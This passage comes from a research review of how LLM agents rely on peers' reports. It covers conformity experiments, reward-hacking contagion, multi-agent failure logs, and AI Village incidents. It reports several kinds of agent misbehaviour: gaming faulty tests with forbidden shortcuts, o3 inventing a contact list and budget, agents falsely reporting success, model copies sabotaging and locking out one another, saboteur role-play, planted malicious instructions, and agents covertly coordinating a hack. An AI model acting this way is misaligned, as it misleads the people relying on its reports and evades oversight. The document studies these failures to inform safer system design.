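A larger study, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), found the opposite pattern. It tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters with four simulated peers on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions). The table compares the two studies' results when all peers agreed.

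| Models and questions | Abandoned a right answer when peers were wrong | Adopted the right answer when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models, seven question sets | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| 23 larger models, MMLU | 25.1% | 59.6% |
| 23 larger models, GPQA | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| 23 larger models, SimpleQA | 82.2% | 94.3% |

The larger models were easier to correct than to mislead on all three sets. Among the small models, Qwen followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time, whether the peers were right or wrong, while Gemma rarely followed them. Models are therefore not always easier to mislead than to correct.

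Whether a model could work out the answer itself mattered more. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the more accurate the models were when answering alone, the less often wrong peers changed their right answers (a correlation of −0.92). A model's size made no clear difference. On MMLU, peers that simply gave a wrong answer persuaded models 22.8% of the time. The rate fell to 18.6% when peers claimed to be certain of the same answer, and rose slightly, to 24.9%, when they gave a one-line reason for it.

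Labels can have a similar effect. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, giving more peers titles such as "team leader" made models more likely to switch to those peers' answer. The increase was about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong.

### The effect of past agreement

Agents may also have a history of working together. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) used a simulated quiz called KAIROS to show each model how often its peers had agreed with it in earlier rounds, a simple form of rapport. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the results that follow are for the largest.

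| Situation | Peers had never agreed with the model | Peers had always agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against a plausible wrong one | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the peers' right one | 67.1% | 72.5% |

Past agreement made the model more likely to follow its peers, whether they were right or wrong. This is reasonable up to a point. If a model is right 70% of the time, a peer that has always agreed with it has also been right 70% of the time, while one that has always disagreed has been right at most 30% of the time. But a peer that always agrees may be a copy that makes the same mistakes, in which case its agreement adds little evidence.

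Song and colleagues report that models lost more right answers under peer influence than they gained. The design makes this likely, because only about one in three of the simulated peers' answers was correct, whatever the model had first answered. A model that gives any weight to such peers should lose accuracy. Rewarding models for correct answers during training made them more accurate both alone and among peers, but often widened the gap between the two.

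### Ignoring the one agent that knows

Groups can also fail because they don't use what only one member knows. Suppose all four members of a hiring panel know the same two facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of candidate B. Every member sees two facts for A and one for B, so all four prefer A, although together they know four facts for B and only two for A. Their unanimous vote counts the same two facts four times. Psychologists call such a problem a *hidden profile*.

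Anthropic gave problems of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose it only 17–36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing facts and giving them enough weight.

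Anthropic argues that a general increase in suspicion can't fix both gullibility and the tendency to dismiss a lone correct report. A listener that believes a lying scout would do better to discount a source that contradicts the others, but in a hidden-profile problem that source may have the decisive fact. More suspicion would make an agent harder to deceive but more likely to dismiss a lone correct report, and more trust would have the opposite effect. Anthropic concludes that trust should depend on the source and the circumstances. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness.

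Hussain and Nielbo found direct evidence of this trade-off when they tested five instructions that might make models less prone to follow wrong peers, without letting the models work through the question first. Every instruction that clearly helped models keep right answers also made them less willing to accept corrections. On MMLU, asking models to reflect on their answer preserved 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but reduced corrections by 15.3 points. For an agent that is right 70% of the time alone, this instruction is worthwhile only if its unanimous peers are right less than about 55% of the time. They wrote one of the five instructions specifically to avoid the trade-off, but it failed to do so.

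The exception was asking models to reason step by step, which gave them some evidence of their own. In subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, this raised the share of right answers they kept by 7.2 percentage points and the share of corrections they accepted by 9.6. It had no clear effect on either share in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing an overall pattern in their results, but someone who knew only the written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

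Under the accept, check or ignore rule, telling an agent to be suspicious only moves its cut-offs, but having it derive the answer is a check, which can help it both accept correct reports and ignore wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a tool would have the same effect when models can't derive the answer, but they haven't tested this.

More capable models may also face less of a trade-off, since Mythos 5 did well both at detecting the lying scout and at solving hidden profiles. Anthropic's results don't separate groups that dismissed the decisive fact from groups in which nobody mentioned it, and making agents more trusting could help only the first kind.

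### How accepted rule-breaking spreads

Agents can also treat shared records as a guide to what is allowed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments, most with GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade shortcuts and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most of the experiments, an automated check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted work that used forbidden shortcuts and rejected honest work.

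When the shared record showed a teammate's accepted violation, 94% of agents broke the rule, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The teams had produced these records themselves, so problems that led one agent to break the rule probably led its teammates to break it too, which would exaggerate the difference. When Vaid controlled what the record showed, a single accepted violation still raised the share of agents breaking the rule from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted violation.

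Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission to break the rule. Without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents broke it after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read this. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and led to a penalty. But the record also showed agents how to break the rule, and permission can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 violations, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the violations also broke the rule.

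Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' latest code, without any labels. One planted agent broke the rule in every round, and 64 planted agents always followed it. When these honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents breaking the rule rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share at that point was 12%. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

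Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a violation. After one warning in a team chat, 20% of agents broke the rule when the violation in the record had no label, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled records, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second warning.

The effect could also carry over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted violation during the first problem, 70% broke the rule on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

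Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often violations start to spread this way in deployed teams. Vaid recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected violations from the record might also help, since agents copied some of them, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

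## Observations of agent teams doing real or open-ended work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance how reliable an agent's partners would be. Logs of agent teams at work show what happens when nobody sets their partners' reliability, but someone has to work out afterwards which reports were true.

### What failure logs contain

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, presents the best-known collection of logs from agent teams. It contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such teams. Each trace is the log of a whole run, including the messages the agents sent one another. Six human experts labelled failures by type, and OpenAI's o1 model applied the labels on a larger scale.

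Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the labelled failures, and checks that gave the wrong answer made up another 9.1%. More frequent checks alone would not have fixed the wrong checks, which were more than half of the checking failures. Agents ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 1.9% of the labelled failures. IBM and UC Berkeley, who applied the same labels to agents doing corporate IT work, describe a wrong check as "hallucinating success".

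These figures suggest that agents accepted bad work much more often than they wrongly ignored each other. But the checking labels cover any failure to verify a team's output, including an agent's failure to test its own work, so only some of these cases involve one agent relying on another's report. The traces also come from earlier models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so they may not describe current teams.

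Newer studies show how uncertain such percentages are. In *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from the Berkeley collection, for "implicit failures" in how a run unfolded. Two people then independently audited 45 of the traces. Between them they found 21 failures that the model had missed, spread over 11 traces, but only five were noticed by both. The other 16 may be real failures that one person overlooked, or matters of opinion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as reasonable, because people with different ideas of how to do a task correctly will blame different steps.

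The mix of failures also varies between systems. In *MASIF*, the Magentic-One team averaged 2.3 implicit failures per run, while ChatDev had one implicit failure across 42 runs, although 19 of those runs failed. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) finds that each system tends to repeat a few kinds of failure. The Berkeley percentages therefore depend heavily on which seven frameworks the researchers chose.

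Some collections leave out successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures only in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If agents accepted a peer's claim unchecked in, say, 60% of those discussions and also in 60% of the discussions that ended in a right answer, unchecked acceptance would not predict a wrong answer.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases where reliance went wrong in teams of agents making forecasts. In one case, the later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. The first team needed more scepticism and the second less, much as in Anthropic's scout and hidden-profile experiments.

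### Peer review in a search for software flaws

Anthropic also asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A coordinated group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

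The Mythos group used about 102,000 tokens for each flaw it found, and the independent agents used 310,000. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

None of this measures the quality of the peer review. Anthropic doesn't report how many submissions the reviewers rejected, how often the arbiter overruled them or how often the arbiter was wrong. The 266 accepted flaws could have come from 300 submissions or from 3,000. The reviewers may have filtered out nearly all the mistakes, or they may have approved everything and left the arbiter to catch the mistakes. Comparison with a group that had an arbiter but no peer review would help to show which happened, but Anthropic describes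 no such group.

Anthropic notes that these agents also didn't depend directly on one another, since an agent that misses a flaw doesn't undermine anyone else's work. Agents depended on each other more when Anthropic had groups of up to 80 write a computer game together for 12 hours. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged few of the changes they proposed, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared code. A high merge rate may therefore mean that the agents avoided relying on one another's work, and it doesn't show whether anyone checked the changes.

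### An invented contact list

Agents in the AI Village depend on one another's reports. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs this public experiment. Models from several companies share a group chat and pursue goals over days or weeks, and each agent has its own computer and a lasting memory.

In 2025, four of the agents were organising an event in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed.

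Reid and colleagues, who use the case as an example in their study for the Australian government, explain that agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. But Sonnet had created the file only because of o3's claim, so the file added no evidence and made an unsupported claim look like a report backed by evidence.

The other agents already had reason to doubt o3, which had earlier invented a budget for the event. They could in principle have used their memories to record its false reports, but AI Digest observed that they tended to take claims at face value and write them into memory as facts. Their memories seem to have preserved o3's claims better than its record of being wrong. AI Digest eventually banned o3 after months of invented information, so the penalty came from the operator rather than the other agents.

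It isn't clear that o3 was an opportunist of the kind that reputation models describe. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours. It reports many self-serving falsehoods, but no observed case of an agent stating in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lying. Nobody has measured what o3 gained from being believed or how much weight it gave to future dealings. The honesty condition from the theory of repeated dealings requires both quantities, so it makes no prediction about o3.

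### Votes against suspected saboteurs

In March 2026, AI Digest had 12 Village agents build a role-playing game together. Each agent privately rolled a die at the start of the day and became a saboteur if it rolled a 1. Saboteurs tried to get references to eggs into the game without the others noticing.

In AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026), an agent could call a meeting about suspected saboteurs if three others agreed. The group then had five minutes to discuss and vote, and an agent that was voted out stopped contributing for the day. With 12 agents, an average of two would be saboteurs each day, so a random accusation would be right one time in six. About one day in nine would have no saboteurs.

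In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes how suspicion fell on GPT-5, which was unusually quiet on the first day because of technical problems. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found a hidden egg reference in a script that GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 had to leave, although it was never a saboteur during the exercise.

Silence is evidence of sabotage only if saboteurs tend to be quieter than other agents, and the group had little basis for thinking so. The more competent agents could also mistake clumsiness for sabotage. Tekofsky found that the more competent models made fewer slips as saboteurs, so an agent that looked for mistakes would tend to miss the most dangerous saboteurs.

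The group also voted unanimously to expel Claude Opus 4.5, and this time it was right. An automated scan had found a forbidden word in code that Opus 4.5 had submitted. Both votes were unanimous, but this one was based on evidence that any agent could confirm by looking for the word in the code.

Neither account lists all the votes, so readers can't calculate how often the agents' suspicions were right. Tekofsky names six saboteurs. The group caught four of them (GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5), but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each slipped a reference past the others after earlier failures.

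AI Digest's summary, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which may contain errors, presents the outcome more favourably. Claude notes that only two references got through in more than 300 code changes, and suggests that review procedures, such as the rule that two agents had to review every change, can work. But most of the changes presumably contained no sabotage, so the two successes should be compared with the number of attempts, which neither account gives. The group also repeatedly declared a perfect defence while one of the references was already in the game, the same mistake a coordinator makes when it counts every report as true unless it has discovered otherwise.

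When the agents expelled GPT-5, they lost about a twelfth of their workforce for the rest of the day. Expelling an actual saboteur could also lose useful work, since Opus 4.6 contributed 13 legitimate changes on one of its days as a saboteur. Nobody put a value on a day's work or on keeping out an egg reference, so it's impossible to say whether the group was too suspicious overall or not suspicious enough.

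Unfounded suspicion did more damage in another Anthropic experiment, inspired by behaviour in a real deployment. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, initially without knowing about the others. Their conflicting instructions made them obstruct each other, but copies of every model tested soon assumed the obstruction was deliberate and began to sabotage the other agents' work.

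In many of the runs that ended well, the agents explained their conflicting instructions to one another and asked for a human to step in. 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or never settled. The agents could end the conflict by reporting their instructions honestly, but only if they believed one another.

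### Failures of interaction in the Australian report

Reid and colleagues identify five interaction failures that can arise when one organisation runs all the agents, and seven more that become important when several organisations share agreed rules. The table gives the main evidence they cite for each.

| Failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| *One organisation* | |
| Agents misunderstand or withhold information | The Berkeley traces, and GitHub engineers' experience |
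| Errors pass from agent to agent | A test of a three-stage pipeline |
| Agents agree on a wrong answer | Tests of shared errors and conformity |
| A shared false belief becomes established | The AI Village contact list |
| Private information leaks between users | Tests of models |
| *Several organisations* | |
| Agents read the same message differently | An invented example |
| Malicious instructions spread between agents | A research demonstration, and attempts on a social network for agents |
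| Agents bargain deceptively | Simulations |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Simulations |
| Agents collude on prices | Simulations, and German petrol stations that used older pricing software |
| An outsider draws an agent onto ungoverned channels | A security demonstration |
| Agents acting in unison destabilise a market | The 2010 "flash crash", which involved older trading software |

The evidence is strongest for failures that researchers can reproduce with a few models. In Barrak's pipeline test, one agent wrote a plan, a second carried it out, and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If models chose wrong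 answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

For failures between organisations, the table contains almost no observations of language-model agents at work. The exception is the social network Moltbook, where researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions for other agents. That figure doesn't measure how often agents obeyed. The table also overlaps with the other evidence here, because Reid and colleagues cite the Berkeley finding that about one in three failures involved poor coordination between agents. They treat it as a sign that communication failures are common, so their report doesn't independently confirm the Berkeley result.

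The 45-agent search and the AI Village each had a single operator running all the agents, so neither shows how a company's agent would treat a report from a supplier's agent, whose operator might profit from misleading the company.

Field evidence is thin partly because few companies deliberately connect their agents, as Reid and colleagues learned from consulting firms in several industries. When one agent hands a customer's query to another, it usually passes on the whole original request, which leaves little room for misreporting. Coding tools that split work among several agents are the main exception.

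Companies also have reputational reasons to keep failures quiet, and public databases mostly record harms that are already known. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, did investigate one incident, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face. Such investigations begin only after something has gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often agents rely on one another's reports and turn out to be right.
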